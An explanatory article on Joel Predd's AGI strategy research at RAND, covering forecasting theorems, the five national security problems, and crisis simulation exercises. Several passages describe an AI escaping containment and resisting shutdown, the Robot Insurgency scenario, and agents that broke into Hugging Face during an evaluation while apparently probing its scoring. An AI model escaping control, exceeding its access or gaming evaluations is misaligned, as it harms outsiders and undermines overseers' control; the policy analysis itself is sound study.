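# Joel Predd's research on AGI strategy at RAND

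## Who is Joel Predd, and what does their research at RAND ask?

Joel B. Predd is a senior engineer at RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation that does most of its work for the federal government. Predd directs RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Predd and their colleague Jim Mitre define as AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Predd's research asks how the United States should plan for AGI while experts still disagree about whether it will arrive, when it will arrive, and what it will do.

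Predd worked in defence planning before turning to AGI strategy. They have been at RAND since 2006, according to their biography in the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a May 2025 talk, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. From 2018 to early 2022 they directed RAND's Acquisition and Technology Policy Center, whose researchers studied force planning (working out what forces and equipment a military will need), weapons buying and supply chains for the Pentagon and allied sponsors. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, a research network based at Carnegie Mellon University, lists Predd as its executive-technical director from October 2022 to May 2023.

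RAND now lists Predd as head of the AGI center in its Global and Emerging Risks division, which Mitre runs. In February 2025 the two wrote a paper on five national security problems that AGI might pose, and that March Mitre (2025) presented its argument to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Force planners have to commit money years before anyone knows which war, if any, the equipment will be for, and this difficulty recurs in the later work on AGI.

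### Papers on probability forecasts

In their first years at RAND, Predd also worked on the mathematics of forecasting. They and five co-authors at Princeton proved a theorem about a forecaster whose probabilities contradict one another.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. The numbers add up to 1.2, although exactly one of the two things must happen. Now score the forecast by squared error: take the gap between each number and the truth (1 for what happened, 0 for what did not), square it, and add the results. The penalty is

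(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

whichever way things turn out. A forecaster who had given 0.5 and 0.5 would have paid 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, again whichever way things turn out. So 0.5 and 0.5 is the better forecast in every possible case, and anyone can see this before the event.

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues showed that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A forecast is coherent if all its numbers could come from a single probability distribution. They proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible outcome. They also proved that any alternative to a coherent forecast has a higher penalty in at least one outcome.

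The theorem covers every continuous scoring rule that is "proper", meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by announcing what they believe. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because announcing 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers that person's expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

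The proof can be pictured by treating the two numbers in the example as a point on a square. Only two corners are possible outcomes: (1, 0), where the event happens, and (0, 1), where its opposite does. The coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between those corners, since their numbers add up to 1. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both corners. Moving there lowers the squared distance to each corner by 0.02, which is exactly the squared distance between the two points. Predd and colleagues extended this argument to longer lists of events by replacing the line with the set of all weighted mixtures of the outcomes that logic allows, and to other scoring rules by replacing squared distance with a more general measure, the Bregman divergence.

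Bruno de Finetti had established the link between coherence and squared error by 1974, and Dennis Lindley extended it to many other scores in 1982, but only through a transformation that makes the result hard to interpret. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced the 2007 theorem's continuity assumption with a weaker one and proved that the weaker condition is optimal. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses the theorem to measure how far a set of beliefs is from being coherent.

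A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate. A forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.01 and no rain 0.99 is coherent, but it may still rain. The theorem also doesn't help anyone choose among coherent forecasts, since none of them scores better than another in every outcome.

A companion paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008), dealt with groups. The usual way to combine expert opinions is to average them, which works well if each expert is coherent and answers every question. Real experts are often incoherent and skip questions. If one expert gives only the probability of rain, 0.7, and another gives only the probability of no rain, 0.5, neither has contradicted themselves, but their combined forecast adds up to 1.2 instead of 1.

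Both papers assume a fixed list of events and people willing to assign probabilities to at least some of them, which is more than planners have when they start planning for AGI.

### The Initiative and the Center

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd give the initiative's central question as how the U.S. government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They treat AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a "technically credible possibility", without assuming that it is coming. They argue that if a country dismissed this possibility and AGI arrived, it would have no ideas ready. This is easy to accept as a reason to study the subject, since study costs little, but it does not yet justify expensive measures.

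In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an essay for the *Foreign Affairs* website, Chorev and Predd (2025) add that national security leaders rarely choose their own crises. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and revolutions across the Arab world pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East. These examples are a good reason to expect surprises, but they don't establish whether AGI will be one of them.

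The definition of AGI is also open to argument, because nobody has settled what counts as "a wide variety" of tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND report, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Predd co-wrote, notes that some definitions stress how quickly such a system could reach superhuman levels, and concedes that the world "does not fully agree on what AGI even is".

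The dispute became public in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of an AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. Test scores alone may not settle whether AGI has arrived. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires an AI to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

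RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes an effort to move past disputes over definitions and focus on practical consequences. That seems right for a government facing, say, a new kind of cyberattack, which needs to know what the attacking system can do and has little need to know whether it counts as AGI. But this approach leaves planners without a clear signal that the event they have been preparing for has happened.

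The Initiative has become the Center. In September 2025, RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) still placed the Initiative within the Technology and Security Policy Center, but by October RAND was publishing under the new center's name. Much of the Center's work is running simulation games in which officials, executives and academics respond to an imagined AI crisis. It has run hundreds of them, and *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) drew on 26 games about economic disruption.

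Other researchers at the Center build mathematical models, and Predd commented on drafts of two of them. Abraham and colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their model, two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up and pay less attention to risk. When the benefit of arriving first outweighs the perceived danger, both tend to speed up. When the danger seems greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model is clear because it makes strong assumptions: exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, and both hold the same beliefs about its benefits and risks.

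In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) handled the unknowns differently, by simulating two rival economies thousands of times and looking for patterns that held across the runs. The uncertain quantities were drawn from wide ranges. Under some conditions the follower catches up, but under others a modest early lead compounds until the follower can no longer catch up. The simulations assume that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that people keep control of it, so the results apply only to futures where both are true.

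Philanthropic donations and RAND's own operating income fund this research. Sytsma's report on economic advantage lists DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as funders. Smith and colleagues also named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By contrast, federal agencies provided about 71% of RAND's $469.7 million in total revenue for fiscal year 2025, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*.

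RAND states that donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and it sends reports out for peer review. That assurance doesn't cover which questions an organisation can afford to study, and some of these donors give money because they worry about AI. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million in August 2024 as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money as he chose, and he allocated it to the center that then housed the Initiative. The work began with funders who already took the danger seriously, though this doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

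### Planning under deep uncertainty

Uncertainty is deep when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities, or how actions lead to them. Roulette is uncertain but not deeply so, because every player knows the possible outcomes and their odds. Experts disagree about which outcomes are possible with AGI.

An invented example from outside AI illustrates the other terms. A coastal town has to build a sea wall without knowing how far the sea will rise. A low wall costs $10 million and a high one $30 million. If the sea rises a lot, floods over a low wall will do $100 million of damage. The town could also build the low wall on stronger foundations for an extra $4 million, then raise it later for $18 million if the sea starts to rise.

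| Choice | Total cost if the sea barely rises | Total cost if the sea rises a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | $10 million | $110 million |
| High wall | $30 million | $30 million |
| Low wall on strong foundations | $14 million | $32 million |

The strong foundations are close to the best choice in both futures, though the best in neither. That makes them a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures. The extra $4 million is a hedge, meaning spending now that limits the loss if the expected future does not come. It buys the town option value, which is the worth of being able to choose later, when it knows more.

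The townspeople also don't need to agree on a forecast. The foundations have the lowest expected cost for any probability of a large rise between about 5% and 89%, so people with very different views of the climate could vote for them. But the foundations are worth building only if the town sees a large rise coming early enough to build the wall. If the sea rises too suddenly, the town pays for both the foundations and the flood damage, a total of $114 million, which is more than any figure in the table.

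RAND's recent strategy papers apply this reasoning to AI. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) looks for "no-regret steps". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep long-term options open. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises another RAND paper as a case for spending now to preserve options. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies.

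RAND has a formal method for such problems, robust decision making. Analysts test each candidate policy against many computer-generated futures, find the ones in which it fails, and revise the policy. Steven Bankes laid the groundwork for the method in a 1993 article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, and Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes developed it in a 2003 RAND book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*.

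Smith and colleagues do not cite those texts when they explain how to analyse AGI under uncertainty. They cite a 1996 essay by Edward Parson on what people can learn from games, and they took their format from RAND's older "Day After" exercises. Robust decision making needs a model that can generate the futures, and Smith and colleagues turned to games because games suit problems in which nobody yet knows how the parts relate. Sytsma's simulations are closer to robust decision making. A game can raise a question that no modeller had thought to include, but it explores far fewer futures. The report by Smith and colleagues is based on four runs of a single scenario.

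## Which dangers should a government plan for if AGI may arrive?

Governments can plan for AGI without believing that it will arrive. But Mitre and Predd's warning about being caught without ideas justifies preparation only if AGI is likely enough to matter and the harm that preparation would prevent far outweighs its burden.

An example with invented figures shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose a set of contingency plans costs $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrived. The plans are worth writing if the chance of AGI is above 0.5%, because 0.5% of $10 billion is $50 million. A $5 billion programme that prevented the same damage would be worth funding only if the chance were above 50%.

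Neither calculation includes a date for AGI's arrival, but plans become outdated. If officials had to redo theirs every year at the same price, twenty years of planning would cost $1 billion, and the chance of AGI arriving in that time would have to be about 10% to justify the expense. So the argument works without a date only if the preparation is cheap or stays useful for a long time.

A government needs to estimate how probable a danger is, since a large enough disaster would make even a one-in-a-million chance look worth spending on. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 300 works to see whether AGI is plausible enough to plan for. They compared existing forecasts, then checked whether shortages of computing power, data or better algorithms would stop progress before AGI. They concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and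 2040, or earlier. Their review ended in November 2025, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and a probability close to zero is now harder to defend.

People who take AGI seriously disagree about when it will arrive. Predd co-edited a volume on the AGI race that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the political scientist Sarah Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Both want governments to act now. A Canadian workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, also recommends preparing for a full range of futures, including AGI within five years. But Negele and colleagues point out that a government expecting AGI within two decades should invest and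 reform differently from one expecting it much later or never.

Planning for AGI can also draw attention away from the AI that already exists. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who sits on RAND's board, warned against relying on a future "messianic" AGI. Mitre's advice to the government partly meets this concern. Mitre wants officials to learn what current systems can do, experiment with them on military tasks, and write plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. Learning and experimenting would be useful even if AGI never came.

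### The five problems

In their February 2025 paper, Mitre and Predd list five problems for planners: wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts who can build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with their own agency, and instability. In testimony drawn from the paper, Mitre asked senators what the government would do if, within a few years, an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

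One fear is that such a model would produce a wonder weapon, one that gives its first owner a decisive advantage and appears too suddenly for anyone else to prepare. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike". Countries hold back from large cyberattacks partly because the victim can hit back. An AI that found enough holes in an enemy's defences could let its owner attack the enemy and disable its means of retaliation at the same time. No such weapon existed when Mitre returned to the subject in a June 2025 talk.

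The nearest thing to one so far came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. It announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

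The announcement shows that AI can suddenly expose a weakness in systems on which countries depend, but not that anyone has a decisive weapon. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Neither company had the discovery to itself, but both are American, so this is weak evidence about how long the United States could keep such a secret from China.

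James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in RAND's volume that even AGI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first try, without a realistic rehearsal. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, it would succeed only about 37% of the time. A real attacker wouldn't know the odds, and the defender could worsen them by using decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't remove the threat, since an enemy could smuggle a bomb in.

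This limits what a wonder weapon could achieve, but it doesn't rule one out. Fearon accepts that an AI could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a while, if it cleared its owner's systems of intruders while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors. This scenario is close to Mitre's cyber strike. Such an advantage might win a war against a country without nuclear weapons, or a fight over marginal territory, without making it safe to invade a nuclear power.

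Systemic shifts in power would take longer. Mitre cites Michael Horowitz's 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, for the claim that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it. AGI could change the balance between forces that hide and forces that search for them, or between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones. The country that invented AGI could then fall behind one whose armed forces reorganised around it sooner. The speed of adoption also matters, on a smaller scale, for the cryptographic weaknesses, because a country's safety will depend on how quickly its banks, companies and ministries replace their encryption.

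Fearon agrees that adoption is hard. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. But Fearon doubts that the winner would gain much military power over a nuclear-armed state. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of South Korea, China and the United States, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. This good argument about invasion is weaker when applied to influence, because a country can also gain influence through trade, technology and aid.

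AGI could also help people without state backing build dangerous weapons. Mitre describes a "malicious mentor" that walks a nonexpert through making one, such as destructive malware, and explains the purpose of each step. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, but AI agents may also be able to do some of the practical work.

Fearon worries more about this than about wonder weapons. A government that released a pathogen would risk retaliation and might infect its own population, but those risks would not stop everyone in a world of eight billion people. Mitre's version of the problem covers only weapons, while Fearon would extend it to "mass subversion", in which individuals or small groups use AI to spread distrust until a society struggles to act together.

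AGI might also act without anyone directing it. Mitre imagines a system with advanced programming skills that escapes the computers meant to contain it and operates across the internet. Such a system could be dangerous without being hostile, because a system pursuing almost any goal will usually fail if someone switches it off, which gives it a reason to resist. In the extreme case, its operators would permanently lose control of it.

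In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The break-in shows that AI systems can harm outsiders in ways their developers did not intend, but it is not evidence that the agents had lasting aims of their own or could have survived a determined attempt to shut them down.

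Instability could start before AGI exists, even if it is never built. Leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is close to a decisive weapon may attack its data centres or rush their own programme. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a precedent. Fear of a German bomb motivated many of its scientists, but Germany had considered a crash programme and decided against it.

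Beliefs about a rival already shape AI policy. The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent may be right about China, but if Chinese officials reason the same way about the United States, neither side will find out whether the other would have stopped.

Kreps and Brundage, both writing in RAND's volume, disagree about whether a faster race would make this worse. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, so fast, visible progress would be safer than slow, secret progress. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies cut corners to keep up. Brundage writes that two years earlier some companies held finished models back for many months, while outside testing now typically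 lasts from a few days to a few weeks. Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress. But the harder countries race, the more tempted they are to hide their work, and Kreps admits that a country could gain by doing so while others disclose theirs.

### Why the problems belong together

A measure that eases one of the five problems can make another worse, as Mitre stressed in the June 2025 talk. Mitre and Predd therefore want governments to judge each policy against the whole list. Mitre suggested that senators use the list as a rubric for the Pentagon's next defence strategy.

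In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). If the programme succeeded, no rival would get an AGI-enabled wonder weapon first. The programme would do less about systemic shifts in power, because the armed forces would still have to put AGI to use. Gathering the best researchers in one secret project might even slow the spread of AI through the rest of the military and the economy.

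A national AGI project could either increase or reduce the danger from nonexperts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop well-resourced thieves from stealing their models. A national project could guard its models better, but it would also lead to dangerous models sooner, leaving less time to develop defences such as vaccines.

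A rushed project would have less time to check whether its systems were safe, so the danger from artificial entities would probably grow. But a single national project could not cite an American competitor as a reason to relax its safeguards, although it could still cite China. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

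The crash programme does worst on instability. China would probably notice a project of that size, and might try to sabotage it or attack before it finished. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* examines this danger with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In the model, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Surprisingly, so does letting the countries play repeatedly, although repetition often helps cooperation in such games.

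Slowing AGI development would allow more time for testing and might reassure China, but if China kept going, it could reach a wonder weapon first. Kreps favours AI models that anyone can download and inspect because they make a country's progress easier to verify, but terrorists could download them too.

The list shows these conflicts but includes no weights for settling them, so someone who thinks wonder weapons are likely could consider all five problems and still choose to race. Fearon thinks that neither wonder weapons nor shifts in the balance of power are likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. Fearon wants more attention for nonexperts and, to some extent, instability, and takes no position on artificial entities. Frelinger and Mueller see an all-out race, driven by belief in a lasting first-mover advantage, as a serious security risk in its own right.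 Much depends on how large that advantage would be, and participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise had to debate exactly how a Chinese lead would endanger the United States.

### Where the United States and China might cooperate

RAND researchers Michael Chase and William Marcellino used the five problems to look for reasons the United States and China might cooperate as well as compete. According to RAND's summary of their 2025 paper, they think some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid outcomes neither wants. They don't expect cooperation to happen by itself, and they want diplomacy to begin right away.

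The two countries are more likely to cooperate against terrorists with pathogens, who threaten both, than on wonder weapons, which only one country can be first to acquire. Fearon sees a shared interest in keeping such capabilities away from terrorists, but warns that the technology's peaceful uses will make this extremely difficult. Brundage adds that neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI.

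Countries that share an interest still have to reach an agreement. RAND researchers who modelled the race as a game concluded that incentives will keep favouring speed until countries design ways to coordinate, based on a common understanding of the risks. Checking that everyone complies would also be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but civilian and military AI can be almost identical, so telling them apart might mean revealing military and commercial secrets to a rival. In RAND's volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by giving them distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep their access to profitable markets, but a government that wanted a secret weapon would still have a reason to leave off the watermark.

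The US and Chinese governments began planning talks on AI risks after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to cover shared technical dangers, such as cyber threats and AI help with building weapons, but not export controls. Such talks would address the danger of nonexperts building weapons fairly well but do little about wonder weapons or shifts in power. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects rivalry to keep conflicting with the need for coordination, and advises policymakers to manage both.

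### Objections to the list

Mitre and Predd wrote their list for the United States, and other countries face a different choice. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leading models. They fear that Europe will have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and declining economically and strategically. A European planner could put this in the list's category of systemic shifts in power, but would ask how to keep access to AGI that someone else controls. In the American planner's case, an American company might control the AGI.

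The focus on a contest with China also has critics. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates many US policy discussions, and that both countries may miss a chance to cooperate if they see AI only as a rivalry. An article in The Wire China goes further, arguing that the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Mitre's account of instability includes corporations as well as nations, but if the article is right, rules for American companies might do more to slow the race than any agreement the United States could negotiate with China.

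Some dangers are missing from the list. The editors of RAND's volume, Predd among them, acknowledge that AGI could profoundly affect economies and institutions without leading to a war between states. A list of national security problems can reasonably leave out unemployment, and Predd's center has studied economic disruption separately. Leaving out a government that uses AGI against its own people is harder to justify. Fearon cites a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, a military officer or the head of an AI project seizes power with AI systems loyal only to them. A crash programme could handle all five of Mitre and Predd's problems well and still make such a coup easier, because it would give a few officials control of the most capable AI in the country.

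## What do AGI crisis exercises show about planning in advance?

Officials need more than a list of dangers to know what to do when one appears. Predd proposes contingency planning, which means working out how to respond to a crisis before it happens. Predd and colleagues run exercises to find out what such plans would need to contain.

Chorev and Predd base their case for planning on recent history. They argue that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms these might take. The Biden administration, for example, had wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow so it could concentrate on China. The invasion forced it to rework that strategy in the middle of a war.

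Chorev and Predd see similar warning signs in AI. The American and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a strategic priority, and companies in both countries are racing to build AGI. They think a crisis could force choices on American leaders this decade, perhaps during the current presidential term. They want the US government to identify the tradeoffs and geopolitical shifts it might face, and practical steps it can take now to reduce the risks and make the country more competitive. Policymakers need to be ready to change their plans even if they disagree about how fast AI will advance.

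The historical examples show that surprises are damaging, but they include only crises that happened. A fairer test would also count trends that worried officials but came to nothing, and plans that nobody used. In the Ukraine example, American intelligence agencies warned of the invasion months ahead, and officials used the time to prepare sanctions. Their preparation didn't prevent the war, but it helped them respond quickly. A contingency plan for AGI might be useful in the same limited way.

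Chorev and Predd also predict that some ideas that seem infeasible or unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight. They are probably right, but many other ideas that seem unnecessary today really are, and officials need a way to tell the two kinds apart.

### Inside a "Day After AGI" exercise

RAND's exercises start from doubt that governments will do much about AGI beforehand. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to predict, that the US government probably won't deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, and cite Predd's 2025 working paper, *Riding the Coming Wave*.

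Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the usual version, they play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary defends the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate the real Secretary.

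In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, work out what the crisis means for national security, and debate courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. Then they recommend a response to the President. In the second turn, the expert returns with new events, usually worse ones, and the players repeat these steps. At the end, they look back at their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

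A notetaker records the discussion, including needs that the players imply but don't state. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs, looking for judgments the players had to make, capabilities they wished for, and "playbooks", or response plans, that someone should write before a real crisis. If several groups struggle to work out who launched an attack, for example, the analysts infer that the government needs a faster way to trace attacks.

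The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with many groups. By October 2025 its team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, according to Girven, who works on the project. Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

### The Two Moonshots scenario

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race with China. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the US government for direct support. Its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI.

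The players had to judge technical claims they could not check themselves. They had to decide whether China's timetable was realistic, and then whether the company had built what it claimed. A company that wants government help has a reason to exaggerate, and a spy can report a plan accurately without knowing whether it will work.

A quick test might not settle whether the company's claim is true. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials give the claim a 30% chance of being true. They run a test that a real AGI would pass 90% of the time and a lesser system 20% of the time. Out of 100 such claims, 27 would involve real AGIs that pass and 14 would involve lesser systems that pass. A pass would therefore raise the chance that the claim is true to about 66%. That is a good reason to take the company seriously, but if officials then confronted China, there would still be about a one-in-three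 chance that they were acting on a false claim.

An official who had played Two Moonshots would at least have known which questions to ask the leaders of Nvidia and OpenAI when they spoke about AGI in September 2026.

The players also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they suggested giving AI labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to build its own understanding of advanced AI at home and abroad, and to agree on a framework for working with the companies before the technology became more powerful.

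Players' recommendations depended heavily on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit to whoever reaches AGI first. The more a player believed in this advantage, the more seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Those who believed in it also favoured a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

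Predd's center tries to move past disputes over how to define AGI, but in these exercises, how much time the players thought they had to respond depended on their definition. Someone who pictures a good substitute for office workers might think there are years, while someone who pictures a system that can rapidly improve itself might think there are only weeks.

Players also differed over which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety leaned towards reaching an understanding with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its lead.

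The government could study the questions behind these disagreements before a crisis. Players wanted it to be able to assess quickly whether a lead in AGI would last and what the leader could do with it. If a Chinese lead would fade within months, the case for risking a confrontation is much weaker. An entente that gave up the American lead would be much more dangerous if a Chinese lead would last for decades.

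RAND's game-theory model of the race links the same beliefs to the same choice, but the modellers assumed that link, so their results don't independently confirm what happened in the exercises.

### Limits of the evidence

Six runs can show how informed people reason and what they find missing, but not how often officials would make a particular choice. Even if only 60% of such groups would normally recommend speeding up American AI, all six would still recommend it about 5% of the time. That calculation also assumes that players are chosen at random, but RAND invites them for their experience and knowledge.

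Many players have never held the jobs they are playing. The Robot Insurgency scenario, in which AI agents escape human control, had 50 players over four runs. RAND counted 17 of them as current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 as analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 included only one current or former official. An analyst who plays the Defense Secretary for two hours doesn't have to face Congress, allies or soldiers' families.

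The link between players' beliefs and their choices is also hard to interpret. Belief in a first-mover advantage may have led some players to favour a race, while others may have already wanted to confront China and used the belief to justify it.

The exercise also can't show which of the players' options would have worked, because RAND writes both turns in advance. In the second turn, the American company claims to have reached AGI whether the players chose in the first to race, wait or call Beijing.

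Players can also ask for new capabilities, such as a team that analyses AI models, without cutting other spending to fund them. Their requests are a good guide to what the government should investigate, but someone still has to estimate the costs and compare them with other uses of the money.

Smith and colleagues plan to address some of these limits. In future runs, they may give players a capability that earlier groups wanted, such as a fast way to trace a cyberattack, or ask them to criticise a ready-made playbook. They also hope to judge which policies are best after enough runs of a single scenario. Comparing groups with and without a capability would be closer to an experiment, and could show whether the capability changes players' decisions. Judging whether those decisions were better would still depend on the scenario writers' assumptions about how AI and foreign governments behave.

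RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* presents the games as tools for testing strategies as well as anticipating risks. So far they offer better evidence about gaps in a strategy than about whether it would succeed. They may also be good practice, since an official who has argued over a doubtful claim of AGI in a game might handle one better in real life, though RAND would have to test players later to know.

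### Findings from other scenarios

RAND has used the same basic method for very different crises, and some needs recur.

| Study | Runs | Imagined crisis | What players wanted or feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predd and colleagues | 6 | China and a US company pursue AGI | Ways to check technical claims and assess a first-mover advantage |
| Smith and colleagues | 4 | AI agents escape control and spread | Fast tracing of attacks, resilient infrastructure and a response plan |
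| Shenk and colleagues | 10 | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | Better biological surveillance and early warning |
| Sytsma | 26 | AI disrupts the economy | Job losses that overwhelm safety nets |

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players first had to decide whom to blame. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If an AI that nobody controlled was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

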